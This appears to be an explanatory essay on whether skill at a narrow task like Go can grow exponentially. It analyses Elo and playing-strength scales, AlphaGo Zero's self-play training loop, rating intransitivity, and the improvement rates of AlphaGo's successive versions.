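# Can ability at a narrow task grow exponentially? The evidence from AlphaGo and other systems

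## What would it mean for ability at one task to grow exponentially?

AlphaGo is a series of Go-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. In March 2016, one of them won a five-game match 4–1 against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. That version had learned first from records of human games, and its training took several months. In October 2017, DeepMind presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the exact version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits of the Lee match.

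*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program's training as a loop. Each round makes the program a little stronger, so it plays better games against itself, and those games are better training material for the next round. That sounds like compound interest, the standard example of exponential growth. Can skill at a single, well-defined task grow exponentially, and did it do so here?

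In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go and chess are each a narrow task category, meaning a class of problems with fixed rules and a fixed measure of success. Writing a persuasive speech is not one, because no rule determines which of two speeches is more persuasive.

### Exponential growth and its alternatives

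A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time, which means its doubling time stays the same. If the quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is x₀ · 2^(t/T). Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account with 2% annual interest grows exponentially but takes about 35 years to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, so multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same factor. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. In the table below, all four columns start at 2. The linear column adds 2 a year, the power law is twice the square of the year number, the exponential doubles every year, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 100.

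| Year | Linear | Power law | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 32 | 25 |
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 64 | 40 |
| 7 | 14 | 98 | 128 | 57 |
| 8 | 16 | 128 | 256 | 72 |
| 9 | 18 | 162 | 512 | 84 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 1,024 | 91 |

The columns are hard to tell apart in the early years. The sigmoid stays close to the exponential for three years and then falls below it, and the power law is above the exponential until year 6. A short record of rapid improvement will therefore fit several of these curves about equally well.

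### Growth per year, per computation, per researcher

Exponential growth, as defined here, is growth over time. Many charts of AI progress have something else on the horizontal axis, most often training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games, which is odds of about 2 to 1. Each further doubling of compute multiplied the odds by about two again, so the odds of winning followed a power law in compute.

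How fast ability grows per year depends on how fast training compute grows. If developers double the compute every year, each year's program beats the previous year's by 2 to 1, and ability grows exponentially over time. If they use the same amount every year, ability stays the same. Within a single training run on fixed hardware, compute accumulates at a steady rate, so the same power law makes ability grow in proportion to the hours spent.

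Exponential growth in ability can also depend on growing research effort. Suppose a program's strength and the size of the team behind it both double every year. The program's strength grows exponentially, but the percentage gain per researcher halves each year, and strength will probably stop doubling every year once the team stops growing.

The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* covers systems that work on their own improvement. The rate of progress is dI/dt = A · I^α, where I is the system's ability, A is a constant, and α describes how well the returns to ability hold up as the work gets harder. If α = 1, growth is exponential. If α = 0, each further gain gets harder exactly as fast as the system gets better, so progress is linear. Values between 0 and 1 give polynomial growth, roughly the power-law column of the table. If α is above 1, growth is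 faster than any exponential, and I reaches infinity in a finite time. A feedback loop like the one in AlphaGo Zero's training can therefore produce exponential growth or any of these other curves, depending on how quickly the next improvement gets harder to find.

### The Elo rating and playing strength

To say that ability grows exponentially, we need to measure it with a number. Go has no obvious measure like a sprinter's time, because players have only their results against each other.

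The usual solution comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Each player has a rating r, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of their games:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rj − ri)/400))

Here E is the expected score of player i against player j, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. After a game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so beating a much weaker opponent raises it by almost nothing, while beating a much stronger one raises it a lot.

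The formula is equivalent to an older and simpler one. In the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, each player has a positive number γ, the playing strength, and player i's expected score against player j is γi / (γi + γj). The ratio of the two strengths is the odds, so a player with strength 3 expects to score three points in four games against a player with strength 1. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the Elo rating as a logarithm of playing strength, r = 400 · log₁₀(γ), so playing strength is proportional to 10^(r/400).

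For the odds to double, 10^(d/400) must equal 2, so the rating difference d must be 400 · log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. A gain of 120 Elo points therefore doubles playing strength anywhere on the scale. A program that gains g points every year doubles its strength about every 120/g years, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in playing strength.

The rating formula can't convert AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score into a finite lead, because a 100% score corresponds to infinite odds. A player with a lead of roughly 600 points has a 97% chance of winning each game and would win a hundred in a row about one time in twenty, so the score is compatible with a lead of that size or any larger one.

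### Why a "doubled" rating means nothing

A rating cannot meaningfully double or grow exponentially, because only differences between ratings enter the formula. If you add 1,000 points to every player's rating, all the predictions stay the same, but a program that went from 1,500 to 3,000 has now gone from 2,500 to 4,000, which is not a doubling. The zero point is a convention, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

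Researchers can choose any zero point for a rating scale, and current practice varies. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a chess competition among language models available in February 2026 and sets the lowest-rated one to 0. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has 525 points and its o3 has 1,009, nearly double. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares language models at board games, centres its ratings on 1,500. Adding 1,500 points to both chess ratings would shrink o3's lead from 92% to 24%, but its expected score against GPT-5 mini would still be 94%. Jones set perfect play to 0, so every weaker player has a negative rating, and a Hex program's rating halves when it improves from −1,000 to −500.

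Playing strength does not have this problem. Neumann and Gros point out that adding a constant to every Elo rating multiplies every strength by the same factor. The ratios between strengths stay the same, so "twice as strong" means the same thing to everyone who uses the model.

A claim of exponential growth in Elo can still make sense if it is about gains. A rating that grows exponentially above some baseline has the form a + b · c^t, with c greater than 1. Subtracting each period's rating from the next removes the arbitrary baseline a and leaves a series of gains, each c times the one before. Growth in Elo is therefore exponential only if gains over successive equal periods rise by a constant factor. Yearly gains of 50, 100 and 200 points fit this pattern. Gains of 120, 120 and 120 are linear growth, and gains of 400, 200 and 100 mean the program's improvement is slowing, despite the large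 gain in the first year.

To pass this test, playing strength must grow much faster than exponentially. Successive gains of 120, 240 and 480 points over equal periods multiply strength by 2, then 4, then 16, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The test also needs more data than people usually use. Three ratings give two gains and only one ratio between gains, so checking whether the ratio stays constant takes at least four ratings. The ratings must also be precise. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a technical report on a chess-playing neural network, gives error ranges of about ±30 Elo points for 1,000 games and ±70 for 100. If a program gains 100, 120 and 144 points in successive years, which is exponential growth in Elo at 20% a year, its third gain exceeds its first by 44 points. With 1,000 games behind each of the four ratings, the uncertainty on that difference is about ±60, which is too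 large to distinguish the series from a constant gain of 120 a year.

### A program that gains 120 points a year

Suppose a program starts with a rating of 1,500 and gains 120 points every year for ten years. The table shows its rating, its playing strength relative to the first version, and its expected score against an opponent whose rating stays at 2,100.

| Year | Elo rating | Playing strength | Score against the fixed opponent |
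|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 1,740 | 4 | 11% |
| 4 | 1,980 | 16 | 33% |
| 6 | 2,220 | 63 | 67% |
| 8 | 2,460 | 251 | 89% |
| 10 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 97% |

The program's Elo rises in a straight line, while its playing strength grows exponentially, doubling every year. Its win rate against the fixed opponent follows a sigmoid. It hardly rises at first, then climbs quickly from one game in three to two in three, and finally levels off. The program improves at the same pace throughout, and the plateau comes from the choice of opponent. Someone who followed only the last column might instead report a sudden breakthrough around year 5 and stagnation by year 10.

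People have drawn opposite conclusions from real data for the same reason. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charts the Elo ratings of chess computers since the 1980s, which rise in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. The post treats Elo as the "natural measure" of chess skill and takes the chart as evidence that exponential growth in computing power and algorithms produced only linear improvement. On the scale of playing strength, the same line is exponential growth. The inputs may still have grown faster than the output, but both grew exponentially.

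The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is sceptical of both the Elo and Bradley–Terry scales. It argues that Elo is a real scale of winning chances but reveals little about ability apart from beating others. If a student's chance of outscoring a classmate on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, the log-odds rise in equal steps, but those steps are not units of mathematical ability. A comment on the post defends the Bradley–Terry number because doubling it doubles the odds against any opponent, and treats Elo as merely its logarithm. Another forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, classes Elo as a "toy" metric, a crisp measurement whose units belong to the activity itself. It contrasts these with "natural" metrics, which estimate a quantity in the outside world, such as the length of task an AI system can complete.

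The sceptical point matters little for a single game, because skill at Go consists of beating others and a scale of winning chances measures that directly. It matters more when someone applies a growth rate from Go to ability in general. Even within one game, a claim of exponential growth has to name the scale. In the equation for self-improvement, a program whose Elo rating rises at a constant rate has α = 0 if I stands for the Elo rating, and α = 1 if I stands for playing strength. Playing strength is more useful for the question here, because doubling is meaningful on that scale.

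### What Elo takes for granted

Elo ratings assume that one number can describe a player's strength. This requires transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is completely non-transitive, and Jones notes that Elo ratings are uninformative for it.

Partial violations are harder to notice because the system still produces plausible ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that when results do not fit Elo's assumptions, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B in two games out of three, B beats C in two out of three, and C beats A in two out of three. If A and C never meet, the system puts A 120 points above B and B 120 above C. If A and B never meet, it puts B above C and C above A, so A drops from first to last without playing any differently.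 The paper also shows that for any fixed schedule of pairings that links all the players, the system has a unique set of ratings to settle around, so the problem cannot be detected from the ratings alone.

Cycles like this exist in Go, even when one of the players is superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders. But it loses to most amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Its rating would be about 600 points above KataGo's if based only on their games against each other, but below most amateurs' if based on games against amateurs.

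Elo also assumes more than transitivity. It assumes that the logarithms of the odds add up, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 4 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the system can rank players wrongly when this assumption fails, even if there are no cycles. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each of players 2 and 3, while player 2 wins 95% against player 3. If every pair plays the same number of games, player 2 wins more games in total and gets the highest rating, even though player 1 is favored against both opponents.

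The ratings of fast-improving programs depend heavily on this assumption because they come from long chains of versions. After twenty new versions, each of which beats the last by 2 to 1, the newest is rated 2,400 points above the original and has about a million times its playing strength. Nobody can check that figure by playing the two against each other, because the newest version would most likely win every game of a match whether its odds were a thousand to one or a million to one. The millionfold increase is extrapolated from many small steps, and it is accurate only if those steps add up.

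The choice of opponents also affects ratings in more ordinary ways. Badanin rated the chess program Matilda at 3,009 from games against one opponent, the Stockfish engine limited to a strength of 2,000, but at 2,674 from a Bradley–Terry fit to all 64,746 games among 20 players. The 335-point gap is a factor of about seven in playing strength, or nearly three doublings, although the program had not changed. Matilda came first by either method, and Badanin considers the ranking more reliable than the numbers. One of Badanin's networks was rated 1,890 against the weakened Stockfish, below two rivals at 2,001 and 2,021, but then beat both of them head to head.

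Silver and colleagues faced the pool problem when they rated AlphaGo. They computed the final ratings of its versions using its matches against two human professionals, Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui, because they write that the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The ratings along AlphaGo Zero's training curve come from games between successive versions of the program, with further games against older programs to anchor the scale.

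## How does self-play make a program stronger, and does the process speed itself up?

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Two copies of a beginner could keep making the same mistakes forever. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by using tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. This makes its play in training games stronger than its neural network could manage alone.

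### One round of AlphaGo Zero's training

The network Silver and colleagues describe takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. It outputs p, a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing, and v, an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Training starts from random parameters, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

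Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of a Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows moves down the tree of continuations until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

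Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and N_total is the sum of N over all moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with high P first, but a move's second term shrinks each time the search tries it, so Q eventually determines the choice.

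Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average of −0.1, because the search has found a strong reply to it. B has 5 visits and an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores −0.1 + 0.07 = −0.03 and B scores 0.3 + 0.17 = 0.47, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay about the same and no third move looks better, most of the remaining 1,500 simulations go to B.

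The program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from them. It plays the game to the end and records the winner under the rules as z, either +1 or −1. It stores each position with its π and z. In each round, the best version so far plays 25,000 games this way, with random noise added to the network's probabilities so that the search also tries moves it would otherwise ignore.

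Meanwhile, the training process samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.8, this term is 0.04 if the player won and 3.24 if the player lost. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's, and is smallest when they match. If the search gave B 90% of the probability, B's share of this term is about 2.1 when the network gives B 10% and about 0.1 when it gives B 90%. The last term penalises large parameters to keep the network from memorising its training games. Its constant c, which is unrelated to the one in the search, is only 0.0001.

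Every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the current best network. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the current best and generates the next games. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, did not use this test. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it always generated games with the latest parameters.

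The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had two separate networks, one to propose moves and one to evaluate positions. The first began by imitating human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of moves from won games and lowers that of moves from lost ones. Tree search came in mostly after training, when DeepMind combined the finished networks to play. It also partly shaped the second network, which learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, a step DeepMind repeated several times. AlphaGo Zero used search during training to improve both move selection and position evaluation.

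### Why the search can teach the network that guides it

In the example, the network ranked A first and the search ranked B first. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes one way of choosing moves and returns a better one. Training then moves the network's choices towards those of the search. In similar positions the next network will suggest B straight away, and the next search can use its 1,600 simulations to explore what happens after B.

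The search also gives the network far more to learn from than wins and losses do. Reinforcing every move from a won game includes the bad ones, and the errors average out only over a great many games. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with search, which gives a better target at every move, so nobody has to work out which moves won the game.

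Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it in Hex, the connection game that Jones later used, on a 9-by-9 board. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. Their first expert was a tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. An apprentice trained on its moves became about as strong as the expert, winning 87 of 162 games against it without any search. They then used the apprentice to guide the search, and the new expert beat the old one in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the old expert's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%, or about 40 points. Later in training, apprentices comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds.

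Anthony and colleagues identify two factors that control how fast the program improves. The gap between the apprentice and its expert limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, and how well the apprentice imitates the expert determines how much of that it gains. A search that is too short leaves almost no gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute mostly repeat the network's first preference, so they can produce many positions with little new information about which moves are good.

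*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the choice of moves as long as its value estimates are sufficiently accurate. A random network doesn't meet this condition, but it can still learn which positions tend to win from the results of its games. Charlie Steiner points out, in a comment on paulfchristiano's forum post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random. Once the network's values are slightly better, the search starts to find slightly better moves.

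Self-play also gives a program opponents at the right level. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows that under the Elo model, a program learns almost nothing from playing a much weaker opponent, because it wins nearly every game whatever it changes. When it plays a copy of itself, the result is always in doubt. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum, in which the examples get harder as the player improves.

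### The gap between the bare network and the full program

DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament with and without search. The full program was rated 5,185, and the network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. So the network had learned to do in a single evaluation much of what lookahead does, but search still added 2,130 points. In theory, this multiplies the program's playing strength by about 200,000.

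Part of the gap comes from longer thinking time, since programs had five seconds per move in the tournament and 0.4 seconds in training. Wang and colleagues estimate that one KataGo network gains about 834 points when its search grows fiftyfold. At that rate, the extra time would add roughly 540 points, and the gap at the training setting would still be very large, at around 1,600 points.

In principle the gap could close. paulfchristiano points out that each improvement in the network also improves the search it is trained to match. The process heads towards a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the network's choice and the two ratings would be equal. AlphaGo Zero stopped far short of that point.

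One reason the network alone is weaker than the search is that a network of fixed size has to cover all of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions with the same parameters. The search only has to deal with the current position, and can run the network thousands of times to do so. It can work out whether a particular group of stones lives or dies, while the network has to recognise the answer from similar cases. A single misjudged capture can lose a game, so a network that picks the same move as the search most of the time can still be much weaker.

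The network is also trained to imitate a search, which is slightly different from learning to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons why this is a poor way to learn to play without search. The search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who can't look ahead, and a weaker player without search reaches different positions from those in the training games. They took a strong chess network trained by imitation and trained it further on games it played without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength stayed the same or rose only slightly. A comparison network trained further only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points. The extra training was short, at around 2,000 steps, but these results suggest that the mismatch doesn't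 cause most of the gap.

A bigger network makes a program stronger, but it is unclear by how much. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained large networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16, and the largest still did not match it. Here too, the rating depends on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues note that the same network was rated 2,895 against humans in online blitz but 2,299 in a tournament of engines.

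Better networks don't make search less useful. Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks against the amount of search, and found that a given amount of search added about the same number of points to each network, weak or strong. KataGo's strongest network at the time, trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, still gained about 1,760 points from search with 512 simulations per move.

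This explains how the learning curve can flatten while the gap between the network and the search remains large. The curve shows the rating of the network and search together. It flattens when new networks stop getting better at imitating the search, even if the search still finds many moves that they miss.

### Two kinds of feedback

AlphaGo Zero trains on games it plays against itself, so better play gives it better training data. A program could also improve the way it learns, by designing a better network or training algorithm, or faster chips. It would then learn more from the same number of games, or play more games in the same time.

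Better play by AlphaGo Zero improved its training only through the data. DeepMind's researchers chose the number of layers, the loss function, the length of the search, the schedule for the size of training steps and the hardware, and better play did not improve any of these. The closest thing to an exception was the search settings, which an automatic procedure tuned using a preliminary network before the first, smaller run. DeepMind repeated the procedure for the larger run using the network from the smaller one. An earlier network therefore helped improve the learning process slightly, but only between runs, and only by adjusting a few numbers in an algorithm that people had designed.

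Changes of this sort can have large effects. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same stored games. Switching to residual layers, which pass their input forward alongside their output, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two separate networks into one added around 600 more. Together, these changes increased playing strength about a thousandfold without any new games. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the KataGo project later cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program by a factor of 40. People made all these improvements. AlphaGo Zero could not do this work, but AI systems can now do some of it, and Jang had one run experiments on the Go project.

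Feedback through data speeds itself up only if the gain per round grows, because a stronger AlphaGo Zero doesn't play its training games any faster. Each round still takes 25,000 games with 1,600 simulations per move. The KataGo curves give a reason to doubt that the gain would grow. If search adds about the same number of Elo points to any network, the gap between the network with search and the network alone stays about the same, and so does the maximum gain per round. The actual gain depends on how much the network can learn from a fixed number of games, which probably falls as the remaining mistakes get rarer and more subtle.

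### Ten rounds at three rates

Suppose three programs start with a rating of 0 and a playing strength of 1, and each trains for ten rounds of equal length. The first gains 120 points every round. The second gains 300 points in its first round, and each later gain is 70% of the one before. The third gains 40 points in its first round, and each later gain is 25% larger than the one before.

| Round | Constant gain: Elo | Constant gain: strength | Shrinking gain: Elo | Shrinking gain: strength | Growing gain: Elo | Growing gain: strength |
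|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2.0 | 300 | 5.6 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 240 | 4.0 | 510 | 19 | 90 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 360 | 7.9 | 657 | 44 | 153 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 480 | 16 | 760 | 79 | 231 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 600 | 32 | 832 | 120 | 328 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 720 | 63 | 882 | 161 | 450 | 13 |
| 7 | 840 | 126 | 918 | 197 | 603 | 32 |
| 8 | 960 | 251 | 942 | 227 | 794 | 96 |
| 9 | 1,080 | 501 | 960 | 251 | 1,032 | 380 |
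| 10 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 972 | 269 | 1,330 | 2,115 |

All three programs have a feedback loop, because each round builds on the one before. With a constant gain, playing strength compounds but Elo does not, as in the earlier example of 120 points a year. With a growing gain, the Elo gains also compound, and strength rises by a quarter in the first round and grows more than fivefold in the last. With a shrinking gain, neither compounds. That program is far ahead after five rounds, but its rating can never pass 1,000.

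Shrinking Elo gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If playing strength grows linearly, from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, the gains are 120 points, then 70, then 50, but the rating keeps rising without limit.

Judging by the KataGo curves, a constant Elo gain is roughly the best that AlphaGo Zero's loop could achieve, and it would count as exponential growth in playing strength. Once the learning curve flattens, the Elo gains shrink.

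### What the loop needs

The search needs an exact model of the game's rules. It plays out moves not yet made on the real board, so it needs the legal moves in every position and the position that results from each move. If the model were wrong, the search would find moves that work only in the model, and the network would learn them.

Each game also has to take little time and computation. The three-day run used 4.9 million games and the 40-day run 29 million, all played by computer. The program needs no separate opponent, because in a game that one side wins and the other loses, the same network can play both sides.

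Self-play also needs a clear result for each game. Human Go players usually stop when they agree which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. A program can't train on that kind of agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position without judgement. Its evaluation games all used the Chinese rules. DeepMind also built in the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original, which helped a little.

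The network still learns only about positions that come up in its games. Before the adversary described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained a simpler one that beat KataGo's bare network by getting it to pass too soon. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games looked nothing like the ones it had trained on.

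### When self-play goes in circles

Self-play rests on the assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. DeepMind (2019), in a post about its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, calls this an agent "chasing its tail". Each new version would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, and a rating based only on games between successive versions would rise forever, even though the program would not be getting any better.

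Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game of this competitive kind splits into a part where skill decides the result and a part made of cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Most games have both parts. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof shows that each player can send at least 1,000 bits of information by placing stones on one half of the board while the result is still open. Strategies can therefore identify each other and then win or lose according to any list fixed in advance, including one that forms a cycle.

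Nobody would seriously play like that, and these strategies are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with the most cycles at middling skill and few near the highest skill levels, and they found this shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, including among versions of an AlphaZero-style program. The remedy is to train each new version to beat a whole population of earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of such games, this leads to steady progress if the population is large enough. AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents for a similar reason.

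AlphaGo Zero trained mostly against the best version of itself so far, and Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without oscillations or forgetting. The search probably helped keep training stable. Anthony and colleagues saw the same stability in Hex and attribute it to the search, which examines several replies to each move, so its plans don't depend on one particular opponent.

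But smooth progress didn't remove the cycles, even at superhuman strength. The program that beats KataGo, for example, loses to amateurs. KataGo's developer has since added games against such attackers to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) trained new attackers against the updated versions, and one attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network when that network searched 65,536 positions per move.

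## How fast did AlphaGo and its successors improve?

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. A three-day run produced the program that won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. A 40-day run with a larger network then produced the strongest version of AlphaGo. Improvement slowed within both runs, but from one AlphaGo version to the next, playing strength doubled about once a month between late 2015 and early 2017.

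### The two training runs

The network in the three-day run had 20 residual blocks, each a small group of layers. It learned from 4.9 million games, in 700,000 training steps of 2,048 positions each. In sample games that Silver and colleagues published, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones after 3 hours of training, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

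For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steeply for about the first day of the three-day run, then flattened over the other two.

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run used a neural network with 40 residual blocks and 29 million games of self-play. The program passed AlphaGo Lee's level within three days. After 21 days it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, the version that won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around New Year 2017. At the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a match with two hours of thinking time per player in each game.

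DeepMind rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. So AlphaGo Zero gained about 1,120 points between day 3 and day 21, or 62 a day, and about 330 points over the last 19 days, or 17 a day. The doubling time of its playing strength rose from about two days to about seven. These figures are rough because the learning curve and the three ratings come from games with different thinking times, but that difference can't explain such a large slowdown. In both runs, playing strength therefore grew more slowly than exponentially.

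A rating also averages over skills that develop at different speeds. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Fan, the first version, beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The table gives the tournament ratings of all four versions and the growth rates calculated from them.

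| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain per month | Doubling time of playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 | 1.0 months |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 | 1.1 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 | 3.3 months |

The doubling time of playing strength was nearly constant from Fan to Master, so strength grew roughly exponentially, by about 19,000-fold in 15 months. Elo itself never grew exponentially, because the monthly gains fell.

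The apparent slowdown after January 2017 is uncertain because DeepMind finished AlphaGo Zero before publishing it in October 2017, so 36 points a month is a minimum. To match Master's pace, DeepMind would have had to finish the 40-day run by about the start of April.

Whether the growth was exponential is also uncertain, because there are only three ratings, which give just two growth rates. The two rates are similar, but that is weak evidence of a trend, and nobody outside DeepMind can see what happened in the months between the ratings.

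The four programs also ran on very different hardware. AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics processors (GPUs) and AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four TPUs. A chart by Silver and Hassabis puts the power rating of the chips at over 40,000 watts for Fan, about 10,000 for Lee, and only a small fraction as much for the two later versions. The Elo ratings therefore understate how much better the programs got at using a given amount of computation. By an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling a program's speed adds perhaps 150 to 250 points. If all the TPUs were equally fast, going from 48 to 4 would have lowered Master's rating by roughly 540 to 900 points, yet Master was still rated 1,119 points above Lee.

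Much of that lead probably came from redesigning the network. AlphaGo Lee used the older design in the experiment on network designs described earlier, and Master used the new one. The two design changes together added about 1,200 points, roughly the whole gap between Lee and Master. So the growth from version to version mainly reflects improvements made by DeepMind's researchers, and a program improving through self-play would not necessarily follow the same curve.

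The ratings also rest on chains of opponents. Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee implies odds of about 630 to 1, which no match has tested, and David Wu, who developed KataGo, warns in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* against reading leads of this size as measured odds. Zero's lead over Master is better supported, since their 89–11 match corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, close to the 327 between their ratings.

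### AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017. It overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, after about two hours of training and the chess engine Stockfish after about four. *Learning to Play* notes that in Go it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the board's symmetries.

These times are short partly because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs. Four hours on 5,000 chips is over two years of work for one chip. Training time is therefore a poor way to compare programs from different projects, and total computation is more informative.

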